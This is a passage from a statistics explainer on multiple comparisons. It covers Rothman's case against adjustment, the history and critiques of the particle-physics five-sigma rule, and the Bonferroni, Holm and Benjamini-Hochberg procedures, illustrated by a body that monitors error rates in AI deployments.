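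An option that takes less computation is to train on one part of the data and test on the rest. This prevents the hidden search from inflating the result, but the test has less data and so less power. The analyst can also make the model less flexible, which reduces the search but may hide very localised anomalies. Trying several detectors and reporting the one with the strongest result adds a search over detectors, which also needs a correction.

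### Rothman's argument against adjustment

One response to the difficulty of defining the family of comparisons is not to adjust at all, as the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Pawitan and Sjölander report that most results in epidemiology and medicine are still unadjusted, with exceptions such as clinical trials and large genetic studies.

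Rothman's premise is that running other tests does not change the error rate of any particular test. A 5% rule wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, "whether one or one billion are examined". This is correct unless someone picked out the comparison for its small p-value.

Rothman also argues against adjustment because a stricter threshold misses more real effects. Frane replies that this reasoning would justify any threshold, however lax, and that the proper remedy for low power is a larger sample. That is good advice for someone planning a trial, but a monitoring body can't get more data from a small deployment. Rothman (2014) makes a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, where he calls it absurd to trade one kind of error for the other without estimating how common and how harmful each is.

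Rothman's next premise is that adjustment presupposes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for everything in the data. He thinks no empirical scientist should accept this, since science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Frane has the better argument here, because the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false alarm even if most of the effects are real. Without it, two true null hypotheses are enough to raise that chance from 5% to almost 10%, whether or not the other effects are real.

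Rothman says scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong, and that adjustment leads them to dismiss some associations as chance without examining them further. Frane answers that a non-significant result only means the evidence so far is insufficient, and that nothing prevents further study. Both points are reasonable, but they leave out the number of leads. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists spent about two decades testing individual candidate genes and could replicate few of the findings. The field then accepted a very strict significance threshold, even though it would miss many real effects.

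How well Rothman's conclusion holds depends mostly on how common real effects are. The 5% rule has 68% power to detect a rise from 2% to 2.3%. If half of 100 comparisons involved such a rise, the rule would produce about 34 correct alarms and 2.5 false ones, so adjustment would do more harm than good. For the monitoring body, where one comparison in 1,000 involves a real shift, the same rule would produce 68 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Rothman accepts something close to this when he writes that adjustment would make sense if scientists were studying random numbers, and that some sceptics think genome-wide studies come close to that.

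Savitz and Olshan (1998) argue for a narrower exemption in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, which covers analysts who only describe data. Under it, a monthly table of all 100,000 error rates, complaint counts and refusal rates would need no adjustment, but a press release about the most extreme row would.

### One comparison, two agencies

Pawitan and Sjölander give a case in which the family of comparisons seems to change the evidence. A study compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, which measures how well patients can function. Multiplied by ten, it becomes 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level. But if a second research group, interested only in the Karnofsky index, asks for that one variable, it makes only one comparison and can report a significant result from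 the same patients.

Suppose two agencies check the customer-service deployment. Agency A checks only that deployment, while agency B checks 10,000 deployments, including that one. Both find 250 errors in 10,000 of its answers, where 200 were expected, which gives a p-value of about 0.00018. Agency A has what looks like strong evidence of a problem. Agency B would expect about two results this extreme by chance across all its checks, and has an 83% chance of at least one. Should the agencies reach different conclusions about this deployment?

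The two agencies should agree about the deployment itself if they have the same background knowledge. A count of 250 is about 370 times as probable if the true error rate has risen to 2.5% as it is if the rate is still 2%. If one deployment in 1,000 has had such a rise and the rest have not changed, the probability that this deployment's rate has risen is 27%. This holds for both agencies, because the calculation does not use the number of other deployments that B checked.

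But Agency A may have had a reason to choose this deployment. If customers had already complained, and one in ten deployments with such complaints has this problem, the probability that this one has it is 98%. The difference comes from the complaints, and B could use them too if it knew about them. *Entropic taming of the Look Elsewhere Effect* (Rédei and Gömöri, 2023) proposes a correction along these lines. It equals Bonferroni's when every place is equally likely to contain the effect and disappears when the searcher is certain where to look.

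B's other results can also help both agencies estimate how common real problems are, which A can't do from a single deployment. If far more than two deployments had deviations this large, real problems would probably be more common than one in 1,000, and this alarm would be more credible.

The agencies can still reasonably use different rules for raising alarms. With a 5% rule, A would raise a false alarm about once every 20 months, while B would raise about 500 every month. B needs a stricter rule to keep its workload manageable, even though the evidence about any given deployment is the same for both agencies.

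A's claim to a small family also depends on its account of how it chose the deployment. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that if the first research group had contacted the second, the adjustment would seem necessary again, because the first group could have contacted a group interested in whichever variable had come out best. They say that such contacts are often haphazard in practice, and that it would be impossible to formalise who raised the subject first. If someone at B had pointed A to the deployment, A's single comparison would be part of B's search.

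The same problem can arise when the people making the comparisons have no contact with each other. Suppose 10,000 small agencies each check one deployment, and only those with an alarm issue a press release. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 agencies would issue one even if nothing had changed anywhere. Each agency made only one comparison, but anyone reading the press releases is seeing the results of a search through 10,000.

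### Declaring the family in advance

A study's main tests are a sensible family to adjust for, because readers usually want to know about that particular study. Critics of adjustment often say that any family is arbitrary, since it could include every test in a researcher's career. Frane replies that the choice is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of a sample size.

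A searcher who chooses the family of comparisons after seeing the results can make almost anything look significant. The monitoring body could split its 100,000 comparisons into 1,000 separate reports, one for each deployment, and correct each report to have a 5% chance of containing a false alarm. About 50 reports a month would still contain a false alarm. If the same investigators have to follow up all the reports, the family should cover all of them.

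Clinical trials deal with this by requiring a decision in advance. Pawitan and Sjölander quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that the analysis plan should detail any adjustment or explain why none is necessary. In their cancer example, the researchers could have tested the Karnofsky index without adjustment if they had named it as the main outcome before collecting the data, even without a good reason for choosing it.

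Researchers can declare the family without deciding in advance which results will be interesting. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a method by Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari that lets researchers pick any subset of their results afterwards and still make a valid statement about it. Applied to the cancer study, it gives 95% confidence that at least one of the three strongest differences is real. The method still has to account for all ten characteristics.

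Grosso and colleagues recommend that physicists report the global p-value together with the local one, and state what they scanned and why. The monitoring body could do the same. Before each month's data arrive, it would publish a list of the deployments, measures, subgroups, baseline periods and detector settings it will use. It would then report each alarm with its local p-value and the number of comparisons on the list. An operator or regulator who would count the comparisons differently could multiply the local p-value by a different number. If an analyst notices something not on the list, such as the errors about refunds, the body should report it as a lead and test it on the next month's answers.

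## The five-sigma rule in particle physics: reasons and objections

The 5-sigma rule began as a rough allowance for all the plots that particle physicists might examine in a year. Nobody could list every one, although physicists can list the comparisons in a single analysis, much as a monitoring body can publish a list of its own. The rule is now the conventional threshold for claiming a discovery. Journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything weaker, according to *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013).

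### A hundred thousand bumps a year

In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles with bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. They used measurements of the tracks to calculate masses for different combinations of the outgoing particles, then searched histograms of these masses for bumps. Many bumps disappeared when someone repeated the experiment. In *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, Rosenfeld (1968) estimated how many bumps chance alone would produce.

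He started from a survey of bubble-chamber laboratories. American physicists had measured about 1.4 million collisions in a year, and he guessed that the rest of the world had measured half as many again. Each collision gave several masses, about 35 million in total. A typical published histogram had 2,500 entries, so the field was producing about 15,000 histograms a year.

The number of places in each histogram that could produce a convincing fluke was harder to estimate. A histogram with 40 bins has room for 40 bumps one bin wide, 39 two bins wide, and so on. Physicists who saw a hint of a bump would also try different selections of the data to make it stand out. But most distrusted very narrow bumps and looked for supporting evidence. Rosenfeld thought the number was between 10 and 100 per histogram and used 10, which gave 150,000 potential bumps a year. He rounded this down to "at least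 100,000".

A 4-sigma fluctuation occurs about once in 32,000 tries, so Rosenfeld told his colleagues to expect several every year, along with hundreds at 3 sigma. Grosso and colleagues calculate that 100,000 potential bumps a year would produce a 5-sigma fluctuation about once in 35 years. That figure depends heavily on Rosenfeld's guess of 10 potential bumps per histogram. With 100, the field would have had a 5-sigma fluke every two or three years, and more often over time, since the American measurement rate was doubling every two years.

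Rosenfeld could not count the choices physicists made by eye, so he turned to Lynch's GAME program. He describes using it on a colleague who has just found a new 4-sigma peak. The program hides the colleague's histogram among 100 fakes, and the two of them walk the corridors asking other physicists to pick the most surprising histogram. The physicists they asked often picked a fake.

Many of the claimed 4-sigma peaks were probably weaker than their finders thought, because fake histograms showed stronger peaks than the real data more often than they would have if the real peaks had been 4 sigma. Rosenfeld estimated that each histogram had 10 to 100 potential bumps, so between one in 32 and one in three sets of 100 fakes would contain a 4-sigma bump. He blamed the overestimates on enthusiasm and badly drawn background curves.

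Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for effects of nearly 5 sigma. He thought an experimental group that had spent a year and perhaps a million dollars should publish its bump anyway, but should repeat the experiment if the bump was below about 5 sigma. If the effect is real, doubling the data multiplies its significance by √2 on average, so a 4-sigma peak should grow to about 5.7 sigma, whereas a fluke should fade. Rosenfeld's example was a supposed particle called the kappa, which had been reported from five impressive bumps. Every experiment designed to confirm one of these bumps had failed to do so, though the experimenters often reported the kappa in a different kind of collision. He compared it to flying saucers, which also keep appearing in different places.

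### From advice to convention

Rosenfeld's advice took decades to become a rule. In *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics*, Staley cites the historian Allan Franklin, who found that some discovery claims in the early 1960s included no probability calculation. The 5-sigma standard took hold in the mid-1990s with the discovery of the top quark. The CDF collaboration first had a 2.8-sigma effect and deliberately claimed only "evidence" for the particle. Once CDF and a second experiment, D0, had passed 5 sigma with more data, both announced an "observation". Over the next twenty years, physics journals settled on this use of the two words.

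In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2014) complains that many physicists no longer know where the five-sigma rule came from and that some apply it without much thought, though he doubts that experienced physicists follow it automatically. Dorigo (2015), in *Extraordinary claims*, calls the rule an ad hoc recipe with no solid foundations.

Physicists usually defend the rule with four arguments, which concern past mistakes, uncounted searches, systematic errors and implausible claims.

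### Past mistakes

Many 3-sigma and 4-sigma effects have gone away when physicists collected more data, and a strict threshold keeps them from announcing such effects. It also leaves room for a result to weaken. Joe Incandela, then CMS spokesperson, told Staley that it is easy to lose a sigma when physicists add data or change an analysis. A result that drops from 5 sigma to 4 is still fairly solid, while one that drops from 4 to 3 is marginal.

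Lyons replies that someone should check whether a smaller share of claims is false at 5 sigma than at 4. Some claims above 5 sigma have been wrong. In 2004 the H1 experiment at the HERA collider reported a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, at 6.2 sigma, but physicists later judged the claim to be an error. Chance would produce a 6.2-sigma excess at a given place about once in 3.5 billion tries, so something else probably went wrong. Staley also mentions a mistaken result at 20 sigma. If problems other than chance caused most of the past false claims, a higher threshold would have prevented fewer of them than the history suggests.

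### Uncounted searches

Rosenfeld based his argument on the number of places searched. Physicists can now calculate the trial factor for a single analysis, but they normally still apply the 5-sigma threshold to the local significance, before correcting for the trial factor. This has the advantage of avoiding arguments about which search range to use in the correction. CMS and ATLAS each reported the Higgs result for a wide and a narrow range of masses, and Staley points out that CMS's wide range was narrower than ATLAS's narrow one.

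Lyons objects that searches vary enormously in size. An experiment that measures the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, produces essentially one number. A search for gravitational waves has to allow for signals of many shapes, durations and frequencies that could arrive at any time. Lyons calls it illogical to penalise the first experiment because the second has so many places to look.

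The 5-sigma margin also protects some searches less than others. A local significance of 5 sigma corresponds to a global significance of 4.5 sigma with a trial factor of 10, but only 3.4 sigma with a trial factor of 1,000. A single local threshold therefore sets the strictest global standard for searches with the smallest trial factors, which need the extra margin least.

### Systematic errors

Some errors, which physicists call systematic, do not average out with more data. If physicists estimate the background badly, the estimate stays wrong however many collisions they record. They must rely partly on judgement to estimate the size of such errors.

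Suppose an experiment finds 100 more events than expected, and the physicists think the expected number is uncertain by 20, almost all of it systematic. The excess is 5 sigma. If the uncertainty is really 40, the same excess is only 2.5 sigma, and the p-value rises from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.006, a factor of about 20,000.

Doubling the systematic uncertainty reduces the significance less when it is only part of the total, because the total is the square root of the sum of the squares of independent uncertainties. For example, a statistical uncertainty of 16 and a systematic uncertainty of 12 give a total of 20. Doubling the systematic part to 24 raises the total to about 29, which reduces a five-sigma result to about 3.5 sigma.

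Lyons thinks dealing with uncertain systematic errors directly would be far better than raising the threshold for every experiment, including those with hardly any systematic errors. He passes on Cousins's suggestion that when a result exceeds 5 sigma, physicists should work out how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring it down to 5, and then consider whether errors that large are plausible.

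No fixed threshold can guard against an error that nobody has thought of. In 2022 CDF published a mass for the W boson, a carrier of the weak force, that was 7 sigma from the predicted value. Lyons noted in 2023 that a later ATLAS measurement disagreed with CDF's, so there may be an unrecognised error somewhere.

### Implausible claims

The remaining argument is that surprising claims need stronger evidence. In Bayesian terms, the odds of a new effect after an experiment are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the new effect explains the data than the null hypothesis does. Cousins lists the largest likelihood ratio possible at each significance if the measurement is normally distributed. It is about 90 at 3 sigma and about 270,000 at 5 sigma. These are upper limits because they assume the effect has exactly the size that best fits the data.

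If the odds against an effect were a million to one beforehand, a 5-sigma result would still leave them at nearly four to one. If the odds were even, a 3-sigma result could raise them to 90 to one in favour. The 5-sigma rule is therefore too lenient for the unlikely effect and probably too strict for the plausible one.

In *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, Cowan (2013) objects more generally to all these uses of the threshold. A p-value only addresses whether the background might have fluctuated. It was never meant to allow for systematic errors, the plausibility of a claim or the harm from a false announcement, and combining these in one number makes them harder to separate. If physicists correct reasonably for the places they searched, he thinks they generally stop worrying about chance nearer to 3 sigma. They still need to establish whether they have found new physics or a systematic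 effect they failed to control.

### A threshold for each kind of claim

In 2013, Lyons proposed that the threshold should instead depend on the search. He suggested values for fourteen topics, to be used after some correction for the look-elsewhere effect. The table shows eight of them.

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Places to look | Systematic error a concern | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
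| Single top quarks | none | low | one | no | 3 |
| Muon magnetism | yes | high | one | yes | 4 |
| Neutrino oscillations | medium | high | two unknowns | no | 4 |
| Higgs boson | medium | very high | range of masses | medium | 5 |
| Dark matter, direct detection | medium | high | medium | yes | 5 |
| Supersymmetry | yes | very high | very many | yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | none | high | enormously many | yes | 7 |
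| Neutrinos faster than light | enormous | enormous | one | yes | more than 8 |

Single top quarks have the lowest threshold because physicists already knew the top quark and its mass, and their standard theory predicted that collisions would sometimes produce one on its own. Not finding any would have been more surprising than finding them. Supersymmetry proposes a partner for every known particle, so there are many possible particles to look for, with various masses and decays. The p-value threshold for discovering it is about a billion times smaller than the one for single top quarks.

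The thresholds are judgements that Lyons offered to provoke discussion, and he does not say how he combined the columns. Gravitational waves have a higher threshold than dark matter although they are less surprising, apparently because there are many more places to look. But the thresholds are supposed to apply after a correction for the number of places searched. Perhaps the extra margin is there because that correction is bound to be incomplete.

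A graded system would also give researchers a reason to argue about how surprising an effect is, since a team with a 4.3-sigma result would have an obvious interest in calling its effect unsurprising. Lyons considered dropping the threshold and just reporting the local and global p-values, so that 4.9 and 5.0 sigma would no longer have such different consequences. He expected resistance, because people want to know whether a result is a discovery.

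### Ten events and thirty-one events

Even for a single search, the same number of sigma can mean different things depending on the amount of data. Lyons shows this with a counting experiment in which the null hypothesis predicts an average of 1 event and a rival theory predicts 10. The experiment records 10 events, a 5.2-sigma excess over the null prediction. That result is about 1.2 million times as probable under the rival theory as under the null.

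The experiment then runs for ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 events under the null hypothesis and 100 under the alternative. This time it records 31, which is 5.3 sigma above the null prediction, slightly more significant than before, but far below 100. The result is now about 120 million times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative. Someone who looked only at the significance would reject the null hypothesis both times.

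31 events should make a physicist doubt both theories. There might be a weaker signal than the rival theory predicts, or the background might be larger than anyone thought. The p-value can't distinguish between these explanations because its calculation uses only the null hypothesis.

This is a simple version of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, named after Harold Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley. In the full version, the alternative is a range of possible effect sizes instead of a single prediction. Cousins gives an approximate formula for how strongly the data then favour the null hypothesis:

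Bayes factor for the null ≈ (τ / σ) × e^(−Z²/2)

Here τ is the typical size of the effects that seemed plausible beforehand, σ is the uncertainty of the measurement, and Z is the significance. As data accumulate, σ shrinks. If Z stays the same, the factor grows as the square root of the amount of data and eventually favours the null hypothesis, however large Z is.

Suppose the monitoring body thinks that real shifts in an error rate of 2% are typically about one percentage point. With 10,000 graded answers, σ is 0.14 percentage points, and for a 3-sigma alarm the formula gives about 13 to 1 in favour of a shift. With 100 million automatically graded answers, σ is 0.0014 percentage points, so a rise in the measured error rate from 2% to about 2.004% sets off a 3-sigma alarm, and the formula gives about 8 to 1 in favour of no shift.

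The second figure assumes that the rate might not have changed at all. Physicists can often believe this about their null hypotheses, since a particle that does not exist produces no events. Cousins adds that in fundamental physics no departure from the null is too small to matter. In most deployments, users and questions change a little every month, so the rate is unlikely to stay exactly the same, and some changes are too small to matter. The alarm at 2.004% may well reflect a real change that nobody needs to investigate. For its largest deployments, the body should therefore also require a minimum size of shift, because a sigma threshold does not set one, however high it is.

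Lyons concludes that the threshold should get stricter as data accumulate, but sees no obvious way to do it. Particle physicists generally keep the threshold fixed.

### The excess at 750 GeV

The two-photon excess at 750 GeV shows how the rule works in practice. Correcting for the look-elsewhere effect in the ATLAS scan reduced its significance from 3.9 sigma to 2.1, which raised the p-value from about 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 56.

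A 1-in-56 result is not very unusual for a collaboration that runs many searches. If it ran 40 independent searches with nothing to find, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one would have a global significance of 2.1 sigma or more. The published global significance did not account for the collaboration's other searches.

There was also good reason to take the excess seriously, because CMS, which has its own detector and records different collisions, saw an excess at the same mass in its 2015 data. The ATLAS figures do not include that agreement, and a second experiment checking a mass already suggested by the first has far fewer places to search.

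Rosenfeld would have called for a repeat of the experiment, and the collider's 2016 run provided one. If the particle had existed, just doubling the data would have raised the excess from 3.9 sigma to about 5.5 on average. Lyons reports that the excess was absent from the larger 2016 samples.

The five-sigma rule worked here in the sense that an excess with a local significance of 3.9 sigma did not count as a discovery. It would have counted under a 3-sigma threshold on local significance, but not under a 3-sigma threshold on global significance, so the episode does not show that the threshold has to be as high as 5 sigma.

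### The 2026 proposal

Grosso and colleagues, including Lyons, propose replacing the single rule with three thresholds, all applied to global significance. A claim of new physics would need 5 sigma. Confirming an effect that the standard theory already predicts, such as the production of Higgs boson pairs, would need 3.5 sigma. A broad search for anything unusual would flag anomalies at 3 sigma.

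Requiring a global significance of 5 sigma for discoveries would be stricter than current practice. A search with a trial factor of 12, like the CMS search for the Higgs boson, would need a local significance of about 5.5 sigma. CMS had a local significance of 5.0 sigma in 2012 and would have fallen short. ATLAS had a global significance of 5.1 sigma and would have passed.

Keeping the full 5 sigma after correcting for the search may seem odd, since the margin was originally a substitute for that correction. Cousins gave this practice as an example of using the rule without much thought. Grosso and colleagues reply that the correction covers only one analysis. The margin still has to allow for the number of analyses across an experiment or a laboratory, which is no easier to quantify than it was in Rosenfeld's time. Their proposal would at least give every search for new physics the same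 margin, instead of letting each search's trial factor reduce it.

Their 3-sigma threshold is for searches that look for any departure from the standard theory, including those that use machine-learning anomaly detectors. They regard such searches as screening. A flagged anomaly would not be a claim of any kind, so the threshold mainly determines how much follow-up work there is. Physicists would publish the anomaly, form a specific hypothesis about its cause, and test that hypothesis on fresh data with the 5-sigma threshold. Grosso and colleagues add that the detector has to show where in the data the anomaly lies, because otherwise physicists could waste the follow-up on flaws in their model of the background.

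### What a monitoring body could borrow

Rosenfeld's method would be more useful to the monitoring body than the number he arrived at. He estimated how many chances for a fluke the field had each year, then looked for a significance level at which flukes would be rare. The monitoring body already knows that it makes 100,000 comparisons a month. A 4-sigma rule would give it about three false alarms a month, or about a day and a half of work if each takes half a day to rule out. The rule would detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.3% in about 4% of months, ten times as often as the 5-sigma rule but only a fifth as often as the 3-sigma rule.

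The body could not wait for more data as physicists can. A particle will still be there next year, so a physicist with a 4-sigma bump loses little by waiting. The rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.3% produces an average excess of only 2.1 sigma in a month of 10,000 graded answers, so reaching 5 sigma would take about five and a half months. By then, a deployment that answers a million questions a month would have given roughly 16,000 extra wrong answers.

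Graded thresholds could help with this. The body might accept weaker evidence when an operator has just replaced the model behind a deployment, since that is a good reason to expect a change. It might demand stronger evidence for a measure on which its graders often disagree. It would have to set these thresholds before seeing the month's data. Otherwise, an analyst could always find a reason to apply the lower threshold to a favourite alarm.

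The body could easily copy the distinction between "evidence" and "observation". It could tell an operator about a 3-sigma alarm as soon as it appeared, using a term that made clear the alarm was a reason to look further, and keep a stronger term for shifts that persist in new data. Having the weaker term "evidence" allowed CDF to publish its 2.8-sigma result on the top quark without claiming a discovery.

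## Two error rates: any false alarm, or a share of false alarms

A fixed threshold of 3, 4 or 5 sigma does not depend on how many comparisons the monitoring body makes, or on how many outcomes have really shifted. Statisticians usually choose an error rate to limit across the whole family of comparisons, then calculate the threshold from that. Most methods limit either the chance of any false alarm or the share of alarms that are false.

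### The two definitions

Let R be the number of alarms in a month and V the number of those alarms that are false. The body sees R but not V. The two error rates are

family-wise error rate = probability that V ≥ 1

false discovery rate (FDR) = average of V / R, counting V / R as 0 when R = 0

Both error rates describe what a rule would do over many repetitions of the same month. Grosso and colleagues illustrate the difference with 20 alarms, one of which is false. If every repetition had this result, the family-wise error rate would be 100%, because there would always be a false alarm, but the false discovery rate (FDR) would be 5%. If 10 of the 20 were false each time, the family-wise error rate would still be 100%, but the FDR would be 50%.

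When nothing has shifted, every alarm is false, so V / R is 1 in a month with alarms and 0 in a month without. Its average, the FDR, is the probability of at least one alarm, which is also the family-wise error rate. When some shifts are real, the FDR is equal to or lower than the family-wise error rate. A rule that keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% therefore also keeps the FDR below 5%, but a rule that only has to limit the FDR can be more lenient and detect more real shifts.

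*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR and explained why V / R counts as zero in months without alarms. If V / R were averaged only over months with alarms, any rule that ever raises an alarm would average 100% when nothing has shifted, so no useful rule could keep the average low.

They also discuss when each rate is appropriate. If researchers test several new treatments against a standard one and adopt one that came out better, even a single false alarm may lead them to adopt a treatment that is no better, so they should limit the family-wise error rate. If they test one new treatment on many outcomes, a few false alarms need not change the conclusion that it is better overall, so limiting the FDR is enough. By the same reasoning, the monitoring body could limit the FDR for the list it gives its investigators and the family-wise error rate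 for a public statement that names particular deployments.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α across m comparisons by raising an alarm only when a p-value is at or below α/m. Each null comparison then has at most an α/m chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most α. This bound holds whether or not the comparisons are independent. For 100,000 comparisons and an α of 5%, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 4.89 sigma.

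In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm published a version that gives the same guarantee and never raises fewer alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose m₀ of the comparisons are null. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m₀ comparisons remain, so the limit is at most α/m₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m₀ null p-values to be at or below α/m₀, and the chance of that is at most α.

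Holm's version helps little unless a large part of the list is real. If the monitoring body had already raised 19 alarms, the next limit would be 0.05/99,981 instead of 0.05/100,000, a difference of 0.02%.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

To keep the FDR at or below α, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the kth smallest a limit of kα/m.
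3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Raise an alarm for that comparison and for every comparison with a smaller p-value.

The ten p-values in the table are made up, and could come from ten measures on one deployment. Here α is 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
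| 4 | 0.043 | 0.0143 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.0200 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.093 | 0.0250 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.0333 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.0500 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.1000 | 0.10 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is easiest to apply from the bottom rank up. The p-values at ranks 10 to 6 are all above their limits. At rank 5, the p-value of 0.048 is below the limit of 0.05, so the procedure raises alarms for ranks 1 to 5. Rank 4 is included even though its p-value of 0.043 is above its own limit of 0.04, because only the largest passing rank matters. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.01 for every rank, would raise two alarms, and Holm would raise three. With no correction, there would be seven.

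Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One group of results covered 15 outcomes. Only three of them, allergic reactions and two aspects of bleeding, met the 5% Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. Lower mortality had the fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095. This is below its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so lower mortality counts as a discovery under that procedure.

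R. J. Simes had already mentioned the procedure in 1986 as an exploratory method, and G. Hommel showed two years later that its family-wise error rate can exceed the intended level when some of the effects are real. Benjamini and Hochberg later proved that it limits the FDR.

### Why the procedure works

If the body raises an alarm for every p-value up to some cutoff t, chance should produce at most m × t false alarms on average. The estimated share of false alarms is therefore m × t / R, where R is the number of alarms raised. With the ten p-values, a cutoff of 0.048 gives five alarms and about 0.48 expected false ones, or 9.6%. A cutoff of 0.074 would add a sixth alarm but raise the estimate to 12.3%. The procedure picks the highest cutoff at which the estimate is no more than α.

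This does not prove that the FDR stays below α, because the cutoff depends on the same p-values. For independent comparisons, a short argument fills the gap. Take one null comparison and hold all the other p-values fixed. Let r be the number of alarms there would be if this comparison's p-value were zero. The comparison raises a false alarm exactly when its p-value is at or below rα/m, and the probability of that is rα/m. There are then r alarms in total, so this one adds 1/r to the false share. On average it adds

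(rα/m) × (1/r) = α/m

whatever r is. A longer list makes each false alarm more likely but also makes it a smaller share of the list, and the two effects cancel. Adding up the m₀ null comparisons gives

FDR = α × m₀/m

This is never more than α, however many effects are real and however large they are. (The limit also survives some kinds of dependence between comparisons, but not all.)

### The rules in the running example

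To compare the rules, suppose each of the month's 100 real shifts produces an average measured deviation of 4 standard errors. For the customer-service deployment, that would be a rise in the error rate from 2% to about 2.56%. The measured deviations scatter around 4 standard errors for the real shifts and around zero for the 99,900 null comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the rules give the following averages.

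| Rule | Threshold in sigma | Real shifts found | False alarms | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3.00 | 84 | 135 | 62% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | about 3.83 | 57 | 6 | 10% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | about 4.05 | 48 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Bonferroni, 10% | 4.75 | 23 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4.89 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 5 sigma | 5.00 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.2% |

Switching from Bonferroni at 5% to Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% finds 38 more real shifts and adds about six false alarms, which take three days to investigate. Moving from there to the 3-sigma rule finds another 27 real shifts but adds 129 false alarms, which take about 64 days. Most of Benjamini-Hochberg's gain over Bonferroni comes from controlling a different error rate rather than from raising α, since Bonferroni at 10% still finds only 23 real shifts.

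A fixed threshold of 3.83 sigma would work just as well this month, but with Benjamini-Hochberg the body does not have to know the right threshold in advance. With α at 10%, each additional alarm raises the p-value limit by 10⁻⁶, so 63 alarms give a limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. If only 5 comparisons had shifted, the threshold would rise to about 4.7 sigma, and the rule would usually find at most two of them. The fixed threshold would find about three, along with the same six false alarms. If 1,000 had shifted, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold would drop to about 3.1 sigma, and the rule would find about 810.

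The procedure adds little power over Bonferroni when there are few alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg simulated four comparisons, half of them null, and found that power rose from 62% with Bonferroni to 70% with their procedure. With 32 real effects of various sizes and no null comparisons, it rose from 42% to 65%. They also found that switching to the FDR increased power much more than using a more powerful method for controlling the family-wise error rate.

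Grosso and colleagues simulated a search through 50 classes of collision, 10 of which contained a signal with an expected local significance between 2.5 and 4.5 sigma. At the 5% level, Bonferroni detected an average of 3.4 of the 10 signals, and Benjamini-Hochberg detected 4.9. The chance of at least one false alarm was 4% with Bonferroni and 22% with Benjamini-Hochberg. Grosso and colleagues think physicists rarely use the FDR partly because a typical search looks for at most one new particle, and a share of false alarms means little when there is only one claim.

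### Alarms near the threshold

An FDR of 10% is an average over many months and, within each month, over strong and weak alarms, so an individual alarm's chance of being false can be higher or lower than 10%.

In the running example, usually between 2 and 11 of the 63 or so alarms will be false. The share of false alarms varies far more when real shifts are rare. If nothing has shifted, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% raises no alarms in nine months out of ten, and in the remaining month every alarm is false. The FDR is 10%, as intended, but an investigator who follows up any of those alarms will find no real shift.

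Within one month, the alarms that barely pass the threshold are the least reliable. A deviation of 3.83 sigma, right at the threshold, is about 1,500 times as probable for a comparison that has shifted by 4 standard errors as for a null one. But there are 999 null comparisons for each real shift, so such an alarm has about a 40% chance of being false. At 5 sigma, the chance is about 0.6%.

In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations and found settings where the false discovery rate was below 5% but the discovery with the largest p-value was false more than 30% of the time.

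The statistician Bradley Efron and his colleagues proposed a measure for individual results, the local false discovery rate. It is the probability that a comparison is null given its p-value:

local FDR at p = π₀ / f(p)

Here π₀ is the share of null comparisons and f(p) is the density of all the p-values at p, which would be 1 everywhere if every comparison were null. The body could estimate the local FDR by counting. Chance alone would put about 4 of the 100,000 comparisons between 3.8 and 4.0 sigma, and the running example has about 12 in that range on average, so about a third of those are null. The estimate is rough because the count could easily be 8 or 16, which would change the estimate to a half or a quarter.

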